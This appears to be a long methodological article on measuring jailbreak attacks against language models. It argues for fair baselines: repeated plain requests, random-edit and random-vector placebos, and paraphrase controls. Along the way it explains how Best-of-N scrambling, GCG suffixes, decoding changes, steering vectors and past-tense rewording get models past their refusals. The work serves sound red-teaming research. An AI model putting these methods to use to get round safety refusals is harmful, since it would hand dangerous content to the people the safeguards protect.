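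The team sent the chosen prompts to the eight tested models again and used only the new responses as the baseline. Every chosen prompt had drawn unsafe answers from at least two of the 12 screening models, or about 17%, but 11.08% of the new responses were unsafe. Part of that drop may be regression to the mean, since the filter favored prompts that happened to draw two unsafe answers, and the rest could be because the tested models were safer as a group. If the team had used the screening rate as the baseline, the Resilience Gap would have been at most 2 points instead of 7.57.

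The safest way to avoid the problem is to choose prompts by their content and send all of them in both arms. A team that has to filter by response should discard the screening responses and collect new ones for both arms. It should also report how many prompts it removed, because the result applies only to the kind of prompt that remains.

Selecting the attack by its results creates the same error in the attack arm. If a team tries ten settings on the test prompts and reports the best, part of that setting's score is luck. Maple and colleagues chose their attack settings using about 15 prompts that they left out of the test.

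### Count the losses too

Filtering has another cost, because it removes the prompts on which an attack can do worse than plain asking. In this invented example, a team sends 100 prompts once plain and once with an attack:

| | Succeeds under attack | Fails under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds when plain | 12 | 8 |
| Fails when plain | 25 | 55 |

The baseline is 20% and the ASR is 37%, so the effect is 17 points (25 gains minus 8 losses). If the team had tested the attack only on the 80 prompts that failed unmodified, it would have reported a success rate of 31% and missed the losses.

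Attacks make models safer often enough to matter. In version 0.5 of the MLCommons benchmark, all but one of the tactics made at least one model safer than it was on plain prompts. In version 1.0, three models (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) were safer under attack overall. Maple and colleagues can't yet explain why. The models may have detected the attacks or failed to interpret the transformed requests, or the judge may have missed harmful content in disguised answers.

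The rate of unsafe responses seems to depend on the type of attack. Role-play and templates produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time on average, and attacks that wrap the request in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. Four other categories, including encodings and small changes to the text, had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%, barely above the overall baseline of 11.08%. An average increase that small could easily combine increases on some models with decreases on others.

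Researchers can investigate by putting harmless requests through the same transformation. If the model refuses those too, it is probably reacting to the form of the attack, and if it answers with nonsense, it probably can't read the prompt. Artificial Analysis already pairs harmful requests with harmless ones of the same type in its index, so that a model can't earn the top score by refusing everything. Applying the attack to both requests in each pair would help to separate real resistance from confusion.

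Some prompts will switch between success and failure even without an attack. If 100 prompts each have a 10% chance of success, two runs of the unmodified prompts will differ on about 18 of them, with nine successes lost and nine gained. Goel and colleagues take many switches in both directions as a sign that ordinary safety and resistance to attacks are partly independent, but random variation produces the same pattern. Running the unmodified prompts twice shows how many switches to expect from chance.

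An attacker might not care about the losses, because they can also try the plain prompt. In the invented example, trying both would succeed on 45 of the 100 prompts. That figure should be compared with the number of prompts that succeed when the plain prompt is tried twice.

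## Give the baseline the same number of attempts

Many attacks make dozens or hundreds of attempts at each base prompt. A fair comparison for them is the repeated-sampling baseline, which submits the plain prompt the same number of times.

### How the chances add up

Let p be the chance that one response to a particular prompt succeeds, so that the chance of failure is 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all K of them fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself K times. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

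1 − (1 − p)^K

Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a prompt has a 1% chance of success per attempt, repeating it on the same model raises the chance of at least one success to about 60% with 90 attempts and 98% with 400.

The formula works for one prompt at a time. Applying it to the average success rate of a whole test set gives the wrong answer unless every prompt has the same chance. These three invented test sets each contain 100 prompts and have the same one-shot success rate:

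| Chance of success per attempt | One-shot success | Best-of-50 success |
|---|---|---|
| 2% on all 100 prompts | 2% | 64% |
| 20% on 10 prompts, 0% on the other 90 | 2% | 10% |
| 100% on 2 prompts, 0% on the other 98 | 2% | 2% |

In the last set, extra attempts don't raise the success rate because every prompt either always succeeds or never does. For a given one-shot rate, best-of-K success is highest when all prompts are equally likely to succeed, and it falls as successes concentrate in fewer prompts.

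### 392 responses against one

In 2023, Huang and colleagues compared 392 responses from their attack with a single response from the baseline. Their paper, *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*, describes an attack on Llama 2 13B Chat that changes the decoding settings and leaves the prompts alone. They reported a success rate of 89%, against 31% for Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack that searches for a string of text to add to the end of the prompt, and concluded that their method was more effective.

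Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the new method was given far more responses per prompt than GCG. For the new method, Huang and colleagues drew eight responses at each of 49 decoding settings, for a total of 392 per prompt. A scoring model picked the response that looked most harmful, and the judge ruled on that one. For GCG, Huang and colleagues refined the added text over 500 steps and then drew one response. Even a prompt with a 1% chance of success per try is almost certain to succeed at least once in 392 tries. The 58-point gap could therefore come from the decoding settings, the 391 extra responses, or both. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also give GCG 392 tries, using the different strings its search produced along the way.

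They replicated this experiment in their own test of decoding settings, drawing 49 responses to each prompt at every setting. One-shot success on the 13B model stayed close to 20% at most settings, but best-of-49 success rose as the settings made the output more random.

Best-of-49 success can rise while one-shot success stays the same. Suppose that at a low temperature, 20 of 100 prompts always succeed and 80 never do. One-shot and best-of-49 success are then both 20%. At a higher temperature, the 20 easy prompts might succeed 60% of the time and the other 80 might succeed 10% of the time. One-shot success is still 20%, but best-of-49 success is over 99%. Chouldechova and colleagues found this kind of pattern in their data. At higher temperatures, many prompts became less likely to succeed on any one try, while others went from practically no chance to a small one.

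Huang and colleagues were therefore right that decoding settings can help an attacker, but on this model most of the help depended on making many attempts. A team could measure what the settings themselves contribute by comparing 392 responses spread across the 49 settings with 392 responses at the ordinary setting.

### Plain requests that rival a jailbreak

The study by Chu and colleagues, whose test prompts the previous section discussed, also gave each attack about 50 tries per prompt but sent the plain prompts only once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the best attack had a success rate of 88%, compared with 31% for the plain prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 prompts, unmodified, to the same model 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the prompts.

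The best attack adds 57 points over a single plain request but 5 over 50 plain requests. Most of the other attacks scored below 60% on this model, which is worse than making 50 plain requests.

The 5-point gap is uncertain because the two teams used different judges. Chouldechova and colleagues expect the judges to agree on most responses, but even a small disagreement could erase the gap or double it. Many of the prompts were also harmless, which raises both figures. Still, the test establishes that the published results can't show that these attacks beat persistence.

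A temperature of 2.0 is far higher than most people use, so the 83% reflects a changed setting as well as repetition. Running the baseline at the attack's own settings would isolate the technique's contribution. Chouldechova and colleagues' high-temperature baseline is harder to beat, which is reasonable if the attacker controls the temperature, since raising it takes no skill. It would be an unfair comparison for an attack designed for a chatbot whose users can't change that setting.

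A mismatch in attempts can also favor the baseline. When Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B each plain request 100 times, at an ordinary temperature of 0.8, they got at least one success on 25 of 50 prompts. None of the eight attacks they tried on that model succeeded on more than 15, according to the same judge. But the attacks had between one and 25 responses per prompt, and the one that succeeded on 15 had only one, so we can't tell from these figures how it would have done with 100.

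### How the gap changes with more attempts

Matching the number of attempts doesn't always make an attack look weaker. In an invented example with 100 prompts, an attack raises the chance of success per attempt from 20% to 50% on 10 prompts, from 1% to 5% on another 40, and from 0.01% to 1% on the remaining 50.

| Tries per prompt, both arms | Plain request | Attack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
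| 1 | 2.4% | 7.5% | 5.1 points |
| 10 | 12.8% | 30.8% | 18.0 points |
| 100 | 35.9% | 81.5% | 45.6 points |
| 1,000 | 54.8% | 100.0% | 45.2 points |

The attack seems to do little when each arm gets one try, but it adds almost 46 points when each arm gets 100. This is because it gives the hardest prompts a chance of success that an attacker can exploit if they keep trying.

For a single prompt, the chance that every attempt has failed shrinks by the same proportion with each new attempt, which is exponential decay. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains why a whole test set usually improves more slowly. The easy prompts succeed early and the hard ones remain, so the average failure rate tends to follow a power law, in which every tenfold increase in attempts cuts the rate by the same factor.

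An attack can change the shape, as well as the height, of the curve that plots success rate against number of tries. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that the share of plain prompts that had not yet produced a harmful answer fell as a power law in the number of tries. When they added optimized text to the prompts, this share fell much faster on weaker models such as Llama 3.2 3B, closer to exponentially. This happens, they argue, because some plain prompts have almost no chance of producing a harmful answer, while a strong attack gives even the safest prompts some minimum chance. If that minimum were 5% per try, fewer than 1% of prompts would have produced no harmful answer after 100 tries. On a stronger commercial model, the share still fell as a power law under attack.

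In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes both the supposed power law and the switch to exponential decay for attacks that alter the prompt at random. In Biroli's analysis, the power law's exponent drifts as the number of attempts grows, and the switch may come only from the limited size of the test set. Any finite set has a hardest prompt, and once the attack has succeeded on all the others, the curve depends only on that one.

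### Predicting a thousand tries from a hundred

This disagreement matters little to a team that runs both the attack and the baseline for as many attempts as its claims cover. But a thousand responses per prompt can be expensive, and many teams will want to extrapolate from fewer.

Measuring each prompt's success rate over 100 tries and putting that rate into the formula with K = 1,000 is unreliable for prompts that never succeed in those 100 tries. A prompt with a 0.5% chance of success per try has a 61% chance of failing all 100. The formula would then give it no chance of succeeding within 1,000 tries, when the true chance is 99%.

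Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, avoid this by estimating how the chances vary across the whole test set. They assume that the chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. From the fitted curve they obtain a number α, which describes how fast failures decline, and then predict success at N tries from success at n tries:

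ASR at N = 1 − (1 − ASR at n) × (n/N)^α

If an attack succeeds on 60% of prompts within 100 tries and α is 0.3, the prediction for 1,000 tries is 80%. Feng and colleagues tested the method on 12 combinations of attack, target model and judge. Their predictions for 1,000 tries were off by 1.66 points on average, compared with 12.04 for the shortcut.

The predictions were too low in nine of the 12 cases. One would expect this from Biroli's argument, since a method with a fixed α underestimates success if failures decline faster as attempts increase. The errors were small over a tenfold extrapolation but could grow over a longer one. Feng and colleagues also tested only attacks. Plain prompts may include many more with a chance of success close to zero, so a team that predicts its baseline this way should check the prediction by running at least some of the prompts for the full number of attempts.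 *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to save money on such measurements by using more of a fixed budget on the difficult cases instead of dividing it equally.

### What to count as an attempt

The simplest unit to count is the target call, which is one response from the target model. The count should include responses the attack uses while searching, even if the final judge never sees them. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, one rewriting attack could draw 25 responses per request from the target model, but only five revised versions went forward to the final selection. A real attacker would notice a harmful answer at any stage, so the baseline should get 25 tries. If an attack stops at its first success, the baseline should get the maximum number of tries the attack was allowed, not the average, which is lower only because successful runs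 end early.

Both arms also need the same way of choosing among responses. If a scoring model picks one response for the judge in the attack arm, it should do so in the baseline arm too.

Counting calls to the target model can leave out most of the computing an attack uses. GCG uses a great deal of computing to search on a copy of the model, and may then sample only one response from the target. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* that one step of this search takes about as much computing as 92 additional responses of 256 tokens each. An attacker who skipped a search of 250 steps could therefore sample about 23,000 plain responses with the same computing.

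Beyer and colleagues took five existing attacks and shifted some of their compute from improving the prompt to sampling more responses. With total compute unchanged, the success rate rose by up to 37 percentage points. They also tested the prompts from each stage of the search separately and found that, for most of the attacks, later prompts were barely more effective than the first. Much of the apparent progress in those searches came from making more attempts.

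GCG was the clearest exception. Against Llama 3.1 8B, with 50 responses per prompt, it succeeded on 46% of prompts after five steps and 79% after 250. The number of responses was the same in both cases, so the extra search steps must have caused the increase.

Which cost to match depends on the attacker. Someone using a hosted model pays for each response and usually can't run a search that needs the model's internals, so calls to the target model are the natural unit. If the attacker has downloaded the model, they pay for computing instead, and a baseline matched on target calls would use far less computing than they could afford.

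### Whether a successful prompt works again

Best-of-K success doesn't distinguish a prompt that works every time from one that works once in 50 tries. Suppose plain requests have a 2% chance of success per try on each of 100 prompts, so that 50 tries succeed on about 64 of them. Now suppose an attack always works on 64 prompts and never on the rest. Best-of-50 success is about the same for both, so the attack appears to have no effect. With one try each, the attack is 62 points ahead, which matters to anyone who can't try 50 times. A paper should therefore report one-shot and best-of-K success for both the attack and the baseline.

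The gap between the two rates also gives a rough idea of how reliable the successes are. In Beyer and colleagues' tests of GCG, Gemma 3 1B gave a harmful answer to 20% of prompts with one response and 87% with 50. The rates for Llama 3.1 8B were 37% and 79%, so Gemma looked safer than Llama with one response but less safe with 50. Dividing each model's first rate by its second suggests that, on prompts that succeeded at least once, any one response was harmful about a quarter of the time for Gemma and nearly half the time for Llama.

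Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) propose a stricter rule that counts a jailbreak only if it passes several checks in a row. Across 11 combinations of attack, model and judge, measured success fell by 12 to 24 points when they required ten harmful verdicts instead of one. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to 0, so they attribute it entirely to randomness in the judge's verdicts rather than to the target models refusing when asked again. The result is a warning that verdicts on borderline answers can vary, and is much weaker evidence that the prompts themselves were unreliable.

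Requiring ten successes in a row is also a severe test, since a prompt that works 90% of the time would pass it only 35% of the time. For most purposes, the average success rate on fresh responses is easier to interpret. A team can measure it by sending each successful prompt another 20 times and counting only the new responses. If it does the same with the plain prompts that succeeded, it will learn whether the technique makes success more repeatable. Including the original responses that led to the prompts' selection would overstate reliability in both arms, for the same reason that filtering on refusals understates the baseline.

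### Deterministic targets and single-query attacks

If the target model always gives the same answer to the same text, the repeated-sampling baseline needs only one plain request. But researchers should check that the model behaves this way. Chouldechova and colleagues saw answers vary even at a setting that should always select the most likely token, possibly because they had split the model across several processors and used low-precision arithmetic. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two commercial models at temperature 0. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave exactly matching answers 98.5% of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so only 58.5% of the time. Answers can differ in wording without changing from refusal to compliance, so researchers should send the harmful prompts several times and see whether the judge's verdict changes.

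An attack can still get many different answers from a deterministic model by changing the prompt on each try, as Best-of-N jailbreaking does with random edits. Repeating the plain prompt would give the same answer every time, so the baseline has to include changes to the text too. Nguyen and colleagues consider deterministic decoding useful as a control but advise against relying on it alone, because people normally use models with some randomness.

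Extra plain responses are worth collecting even when an attack makes a single query, provided the team averages their results. Twenty responses per prompt give a much steadier estimate of one-shot success than one does. Counting a prompt as a success if any of the 20 worked would instead give the baseline 20 chances to the attack's one.

Some single-query attacks took hundreds of queries to develop. If the finished attack works on new requests without adjustment, each new request needs only one try, and the development queries belong on a separate line of the results. If the developer has to repeat the search for every request, the search queries are part of the attempt.

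### How many tries an attacker gets

With enough tries, many models will give a harmful answer to almost any prompt in a test set, so researchers need a reason for the number they choose. In three of Feng and colleagues' experiments, attacks needed between 223 and 484 tries per prompt to reach 95% success. A simple program could send that many requests, but few people would do it by hand. Each try takes time and costs money, and a provider may notice an account that keeps sending a request the model has refused.

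The attacker also has to recognize the harmful answer among the failures. In an experiment the judge does this, but someone who lacks dangerous knowledge may not be able to tell one correct set of instructions from several confident wrong ones. Software can help narrow the choice. When Chouldechova and colleagues had a scoring model select one response, instead of having the judge check them all, measured success fell only modestly. That result probably overstates how well an attacker could choose, because the scoring model and the judge were trained in similar ways and would tend to make the same mistakes.

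Developers have to consider all their users together. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that a model can behave safely in a small test and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. If a request has a one in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer and a million people each send it once, about 100 of them will get one. Limiting repeated requests from one account would not prevent this.

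No single number of tries suits every attacker, so Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting success against the number of requests. If plain prompts and attacked prompts are on the same chart, a reader worried about a casual user can look at the left side, and one worried about an automated attack can look further right.

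## Compare with random changes to the prompt

Repeating the plain request measures how often repetition alone succeeds, but many attacks also change the text. Some add a string of characters that a search program has optimized, and their developers claim that the model complies because of the optimization. A researcher can test this claim by putting a random string of the same length in the same place. If the random string works just as well, the optimization doesn't explain the attack's success.

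The random string is a placebo control. It makes the prompt longer and stranger in the same way the optimized string does, but contains nothing the search found.

### Matching the random string to the optimized one

The random string should have as many tokens as the optimized one, which is harder to arrange than matching their length in characters. Random keyboard characters break into nearly one token each, while a token of ordinary English covers several characters. So a random string with as many characters as the optimized one may have several times as many tokens.

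The random string should also go in the same position as the optimized one, since a string may have a different effect at the end of a request than at the start. If the search could use any token in the model's vocabulary, the random string should be drawn from that same vocabulary. Another option is to shuffle the optimized string's tokens, which changes only their order.

The number of random strings to draw depends on the claim being tested. A single random string may be unusually good or bad, so a test of whether the finished string is better than a typical random one should average over many. A test of whether the search does better than chance also needs a selection step in the control. If the search examined 1,000 candidates and kept the best, the researcher should draw 1,000 random strings and choose among them by the same criterion. In either case, the attack and the control need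 the same number of responses from the target model.

An early result from the same search can serve as a rough placebo, because it automatically has the same length and position as the final string. In the GCG results from Beyer and colleagues, strings from the end of the search beat those from its fifth step by 33 points. Five steps already optimize the string somewhat, so the gain over a random string might have been larger.

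### Random edits on 17 models

In *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024), Vega, Huang and colleagues tested random changes as an attack in their own right. They used 450 requests from SORRY-Bench, a test set that covers 45 kinds of harm, and made 25 random versions of each request with each of six methods. Three methods inserted a block of random characters at the start, the end or a random point. The other three replaced, inserted or deleted single characters throughout the text, at a rate of about one in twenty.

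In the main experiment, the models decoded deterministically, so the baseline was a single answer to the plain request. On nearly all of the 17 models, character edits raised the success rate by an average of at least 10 points, while inserted blocks generally raised it by less.

That comparison suits a deterministic target. To cover ordinary sampling, Vega and colleagues reran eight models at a temperature of 1.0, with 25 responses in each arm. The table shows the success rate of the plain requests and the change in percentage points when each of the 25 tries used a random suffix or random deletions.

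| Model | Plain, deterministic | Suffix | Deletions | Plain, 25 samples | Suffix | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.1% | +3.8 | +14.7 | 26.0% | −3.3 | +6.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.6% | +2.4 | +16.4 | 44.9% | −11.6 | +4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.0% | +2.9 | +11.6 | 34.0% | −17.1 | −8.7 |
| Phi 3 Small | 16.7% | +6.2 | +21.3 | 40.0% | −10.0 | +6.7 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 46.7% | +10.0 | +19.8 | 77.3% | −11.3 | −2.7 |
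| Vicuna 7B | 41.3% | +10.0 | +20.0 | 87.3% | −24.2 | −17.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.3% | +20.7 | +19.8 | 91.6% | −1.8 | −1.1 |
| Zephyr 7B | 85.6% | +7.6 | +10.7 | 98.0% | −3.3 | −1.6 |

Random suffixes did better than the plain baseline on all eight models in the first comparison but worse on all eight in the second. Deletions still helped on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Phi 3 but not on the other five. The reversal for random suffixes came from a higher baseline. On Llama 3.1, for example, the plain baseline rose from 14.0% to 34.0%, while random suffixes succeeded on 16.9% of requests in both experiments.

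The scoring rule also affects whether character edits appear to help or hurt. Vega and colleagues counted a plain request as a success if the judge flagged at least one of its 25 answers, but they required two for deletions and insertions and three for replacements. They set higher thresholds for edits because the judge made more mistakes on them. When people found no compliant answer among the 25, the judge still flagged at least one in 2.4% of cases for plain requests and in 16% to 20% for character edits. When one flagged answer was enough for both plain requests and edits, character edits helped on average on five of the eight models, though some of that gain must come from the judge's mistakes.

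This problem can't explain the suffix results. The same one-in-25 rule applied to suffixes and plain requests, and the judge's errors favored the suffixes, with false alarms in 12.5% of cases. On these models, trying 25 random suffixes does seem to work less well than making the plain request 25 times.

The baseline also affected a practical recommendation. Random changes gained less when the models sampled their answers, because the plain baseline rose. Vega and colleagues concluded from the smaller gains that sampling tends to make models safer, and they suggested that providers might restrict deterministic decoding. But deletions succeeded on more requests with sampling than without it on six of the eight models, and the rate barely changed on the other two, so the restriction would leave attackers with the setting that works better for them.

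The same study compared two designed attacks with random changes, giving each method 25 to 27 tries and using deterministic decoding. PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, beat the best kind of random change on all eight models, and by at least 50 points on the three Llama models. DeepInception, which wraps the request in layers of fiction, raised success by 7.8 points on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 19.1 for the best random change, and by 24.2 points on Llama 3 8B, compared with 25.1. Choosing the best of six random methods after seeing the results slightly favors the random changes. Even so, a paper that compared DeepInception only with one plain request would have reported gains on both models that random changes could match.

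### Best-of-N jailbreaking

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) took random edits much further in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. Their program scrambles the letters inside words, randomly changes capitalization and alters occasional characters. It sends the result to the model and repeats this with new versions until it gets a harmful answer or runs out of attempts. They ran it on 159 requests from HarmBench and manually checked every answer the judge flagged.

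With up to 10,000 tries per request, the attack succeeded on 78% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time. When each request was sent once, unchanged, only one of the 159 succeeded (0.6%). On Gemini 1.5 Pro, the rates were 50% and 0%.

Hughes and colleagues also sent each plain request 500 times at the same temperature, to separate the effect of the edits from that of the extra tries. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, sending 500 edited versions of each request succeeded on 24% of requests. This was 3.5 times the rate for 500 plain copies, so the plain rate must have been about 7%.

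The figures for the other two models conflict. The main text gives the attack a success rate of 56% on GPT-4o, or 22 times the baseline, and 68% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or 3.5 times the baseline. But the paper's cost table gives 66% for GPT-4o and 57% for Sonnet. The two names are probably switched in the main text, in which case the factor of 22 belongs to Sonnet. Dividing each success rate by its factor gives a baseline of about 2.5% for one model and 19% for the other.

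Either way, the edits added roughly 50 points on both models and 17 on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Best-of-N's success therefore doesn't come only from repeated attempts, but comparing it with a single plain request greatly exaggerates how much the edits contribute on at least some models.

This seems to contradict the results from Vega and colleagues, where random changes often did worse than an equal number of plain requests. Several differences between the experiments could explain it. Hughes and colleagues allowed 20 times as many tries, and an attack whose success rate climbs steeply can do worse than plain requests at 25 tries but better at 500. They also changed far more of the text, and they tested commercial models that almost never answered the plain requests, which left much more room for improvement. Neither study varied these factors enough to show which matters most.

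The plain baseline stopped at 500 tries, so the attack's 78% success rate at 10,000 has no matching baseline. Extrapolating the plain curve to 10,000 would give only an estimate. Hughes and colleagues extrapolated the attack's own curve by fitting a power law to the first 1,000 tries, and predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 points on text. They note that the forecasts were consistently too low for the models that the attack broke most often.

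There is reason to be careful with the power law, which Biroli's later reanalysis disputes. In experiments that added random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, the exponent rose from about 0.1 to above 2 within the first thousand tries. Biroli proposes a five-parameter formula instead. Fitted to at most 100 random changes per prompt, it predicted the share of prompts still unbroken at up to 10,000 changes to within a factor of about 1.2 on two small open models. The method of Feng and colleagues, described earlier, was off by a factor of about 1.7 on one model and nearly 2 on the other. Biroli tested the formula only on random changes, not on repeated plain requests.

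Biroli also separates the number of random changes from the number of answers to each changed prompt. Best-of-N takes one answer per version, but a control with 500 tries could use 500 versions or 50 versions with ten answers each. While the number of answers per version is small, an extra answer helps about as much as a new version. Beyond some point it helps less, because more tries rarely succeed on a version that the model firmly refuses. In the fitted values, that point is about two answers for Llama 3.1 8B and 15 for Gemma 2 9B. A control that took all 500 answers from one random version would understate what random changes can do.

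### Why random changes have effects of their own

A placebo should ideally have no effect, but random changes to a prompt can have a substantial one. One likely reason is tokenization, the way text is split into pieces for the model. A common word is usually a single token, but removing a letter may break it into several unfamiliar ones. The model can often still work out the meaning, but Vega and colleagues suggest that the new sequence of tokens looks unlike the requests in its safety training, so the model is less likely to refuse.

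The results fit this explanation, though they don't prove it. Deleting or replacing characters disrupts the tokens of the request itself, while adding a random suffix leaves them nearly intact. Character edits were more effective than random suffixes on most models. More intense character edits tended to work better, but longer inserted blocks made little difference.

The particular edit also affects whether a prompt succeeds, apart from the randomness of sampling. Hughes and colleagues sent each successful edited prompt another 100 times at the same temperature. The prompts worked again 46% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Pro. They considered these rates low and concluded that the attack exploits randomness instead of finding reliable wording. The rates are low for a finished jailbreak but high compared with plain requests. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, 500 tries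 at each unedited request succeeded on only about 7% of requests, so if the edits had no effect, a successful prompt should hardly ever have worked again.

Biroli found more direct evidence that some random changes leave the target much closer to complying than others. A simple statistical model explained 69% of the variation in success between noisy versions of the same prompt, on data not used to fit it. Its only input was the target's internal state just after the target had read the noisy prompt and before it had written anything.

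Random text can also make a model refuse. Vega and colleagues tested a version of Zephyr 7B that its developers had trained to resist GCG. With deterministic decoding, it complied with 62% of the harmful requests when they had no suffix. When they added random 25-character suffixes, with 25 tries per request, the success rate fell to 25.5%. The model had apparently learned to refuse anything that ended in gibberish, because it also refused harmless questions. It answered about 82% of them with a random five-character suffix, but only 45% with a 25-character suffix.

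On such a model, a random suffix is a misleadingly easy baseline. If an optimized suffix succeeded on 40% of requests, it would beat the random suffix by more than 14 points but still do 22 points worse than sending the plain request once. The optimization would have had a real effect, but it would only have recovered part of the success rate lost by adding a suffix.

### A placebo and a weak attack

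Random edits may seem a poor placebo if they can break a model by themselves. If both they and the attack succeed often, subtracting their success rate from the attack's could hide a real vulnerability. A security team would reasonably treat Best-of-N as an attack to defend against, particularly as it takes no skill and Hughes and colleagues could run 100 tries per request on GPT-4o for about $9 in total.

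Random edits can serve as a control or as an attack, depending on the claim. They are the right comparison for testing whether a technique's design matters, however well they work, because they lack that design. When the question is how vulnerable the model is, their full success rate counts as evidence of vulnerability. Random edits should not be the only baseline, because the reader then can't tell whether the edits themselves raised the success rate, lowered it or left it unchanged.

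Adding the repeated-sampling baseline solves this. In the earlier invented example, 50 tries succeeded on 35% of prompts with plain requests, 48% with random edits and 60% with the attack. Changing the text randomly therefore added 13 percentage points, and the attack's design added another 12. With only the random-edit baseline, a reader would see the attack's 12-point gain but not that random edits are themselves a worthwhile attack.

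If the random edits had succeeded on 20% of prompts instead of 48%, the attack would beat them by 40 points, but its advantage over 50 plain requests would still be 25 points. The other 15 points would come from random edits doing worse than plain requests. When a paper reports both baselines, readers can see whether random changes raise or lower the success rate relative to plain requests.

### Random vectors as controls for steering

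The same reasoning applies to attacks that alter the model's internal state instead of the prompt. Activation steering adds a vector, a list of numbers, to the values a model computes as it processes text. Developers use it, for example, to make a model more truthful or less prone to flattery. They typically build the vector by comparing the model's internal state on answers that show a trait with its state on answers that don't.

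Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested how steering vectors affect safety in six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They used 100 harmful requests and vectors for traits with no obvious connection to refusal, such as self-awareness and openness. The baseline was the same model with no vector. On plain requests, steering usually changed the success rate by less than 15 points. When they combined steering with simple jailbreak templates, some vectors raised the rate by more than 30 points, and the largest changes were an increase of 57 points and a decrease of 50.

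Comparison with an unsteered baseline shows that adding the vector changed the model's behavior, but any sufficiently large vector might disrupt the model enough to weaken its refusals. To measure that general effect, the researcher can add a random vector of the same length at the same layer and token positions.

Li and colleagues have indirect evidence that a steering vector's direction matters. They estimated a "refusal direction" from the difference between the model's internal states on harmful and harmless requests, then measured how far each steering vector pointed along it. Under one jailbreak template, this overlap explained at least 85% of the variation in the vectors' effects on five of the six models, but only 2% on the smallest. General disturbance wouldn't produce this pattern or explain why some vectors made the models safer.

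But when Li and colleagues removed the overlapping part from each vector, the average change in success rate typically shrank by only 15% to 25%. They suggest that refusal depends on more than one direction, or that later layers of the model restore the removed part. Some of the remaining change could also come from disturbing the model in general, and testing random vectors would help to distinguish these explanations.

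In a follow-up, *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) steered three models toward and away from traits such as power-seeking. On the two Qwen models, steering toward the traits generally raised attack success and steering away lowered it, as one would expect if direction matters. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering in either direction often raised it. With a template that tells the model not to refuse, the strongest steering raised success by 36.7 points in one direction and 13.2 in the other. If a vector worked only by pushing the model away from refusal, its opposite should have pushed the model toward refusal. The results are consistent with general disturbance, although the figures combine three traits, which may respond differently.

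Li and Kasneci then trained a program to find a single component of each vector whose removal would restore refusals while keeping the intended effect. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering had raised the average attack success rate from 1.5% to 12.5%, and removing the component lowered it to 2.3%. The edited vectors still changed the model's behavior about as much as the originals. This is good evidence that strong steering need not weaken refusals. However, the edited vectors aren't a neutral control, because they trained the program to restore refusals. On both Qwen models, the edited vectors made attacks less successful than they were without steering.

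In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any particular direction, including the refusal direction. With 4,096 dimensions, the typical overlap is under 2% of the vector's length. A few random vectors may still have large effects by chance, so researchers should test many and report the spread as well as the average.

A random vector may also be too artificial, because it can push the model into states no ordinary text produces. Researchers could make closer controls by repeating the procedure that produced the real vector, but with the labels shuffled so that the two groups of answers no longer differ in the trait. They would then need to scale these vectors up to the real one's length, since averaging over shuffled labels cancels most of the difference. If the real vector raises attack success well beyond the range of the shuffled ones, its particular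 direction matters.

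## Compare with paraphrases and with versions that lack one component

Many attacks use fluent language but give the model a role to play, add an argument for complying or change the tense of the request. Random edits are a poor comparison for these attacks because scrambled text differs from fluent text in too many ways. A paraphrase is a closer comparison because it makes the same request in other ordinary words, without the role, argument or change of tense. If paraphrases succeed as often as the attack, those features added nothing beyond the effect of rewording.

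A paraphrase baseline can't show which part of a complicated attack makes it effective, so researchers test versions of the attack that each lack one component.

### Writing the paraphrases

As with random strings, one paraphrase per base prompt isn't enough. If the attack can try 20 wordings of each request, the baseline should include 20 paraphrases of each. The paraphrases should also change about as much of the text as the attack does, as Yang and colleagues' paraphrases of medical questions did.

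Whoever writes the paraphrases shouldn't see the target model's answers, because rewording a request to get around a refusal is already an attack. The team should also choose all the paraphrases before testing and keep the ones that don't work.

Someone then has to check that each paraphrase still makes the same request. A reviewer who hasn't seen the base prompt can write down what a complete answer to the paraphrase would contain, and a colleague can compare this with a similar description written for the base prompt. They should also check that the paraphrased request is as harmful as the original. If the base prompt mentions a victim or an illegal purpose and the paraphrase leaves it out, the baseline tests the effect of hiding the intent as well as rewording.

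### The past-tense attack

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) tested a very simple rewording. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn 100 harmful requests into questions about how people did such things in the past, with 20 versions of each request. They counted a request as a success if GPT-4 judged at least one of the answers harmful. On GPT-4o, the success rate rose from 1% for direct requests to 88% for the reworded ones.

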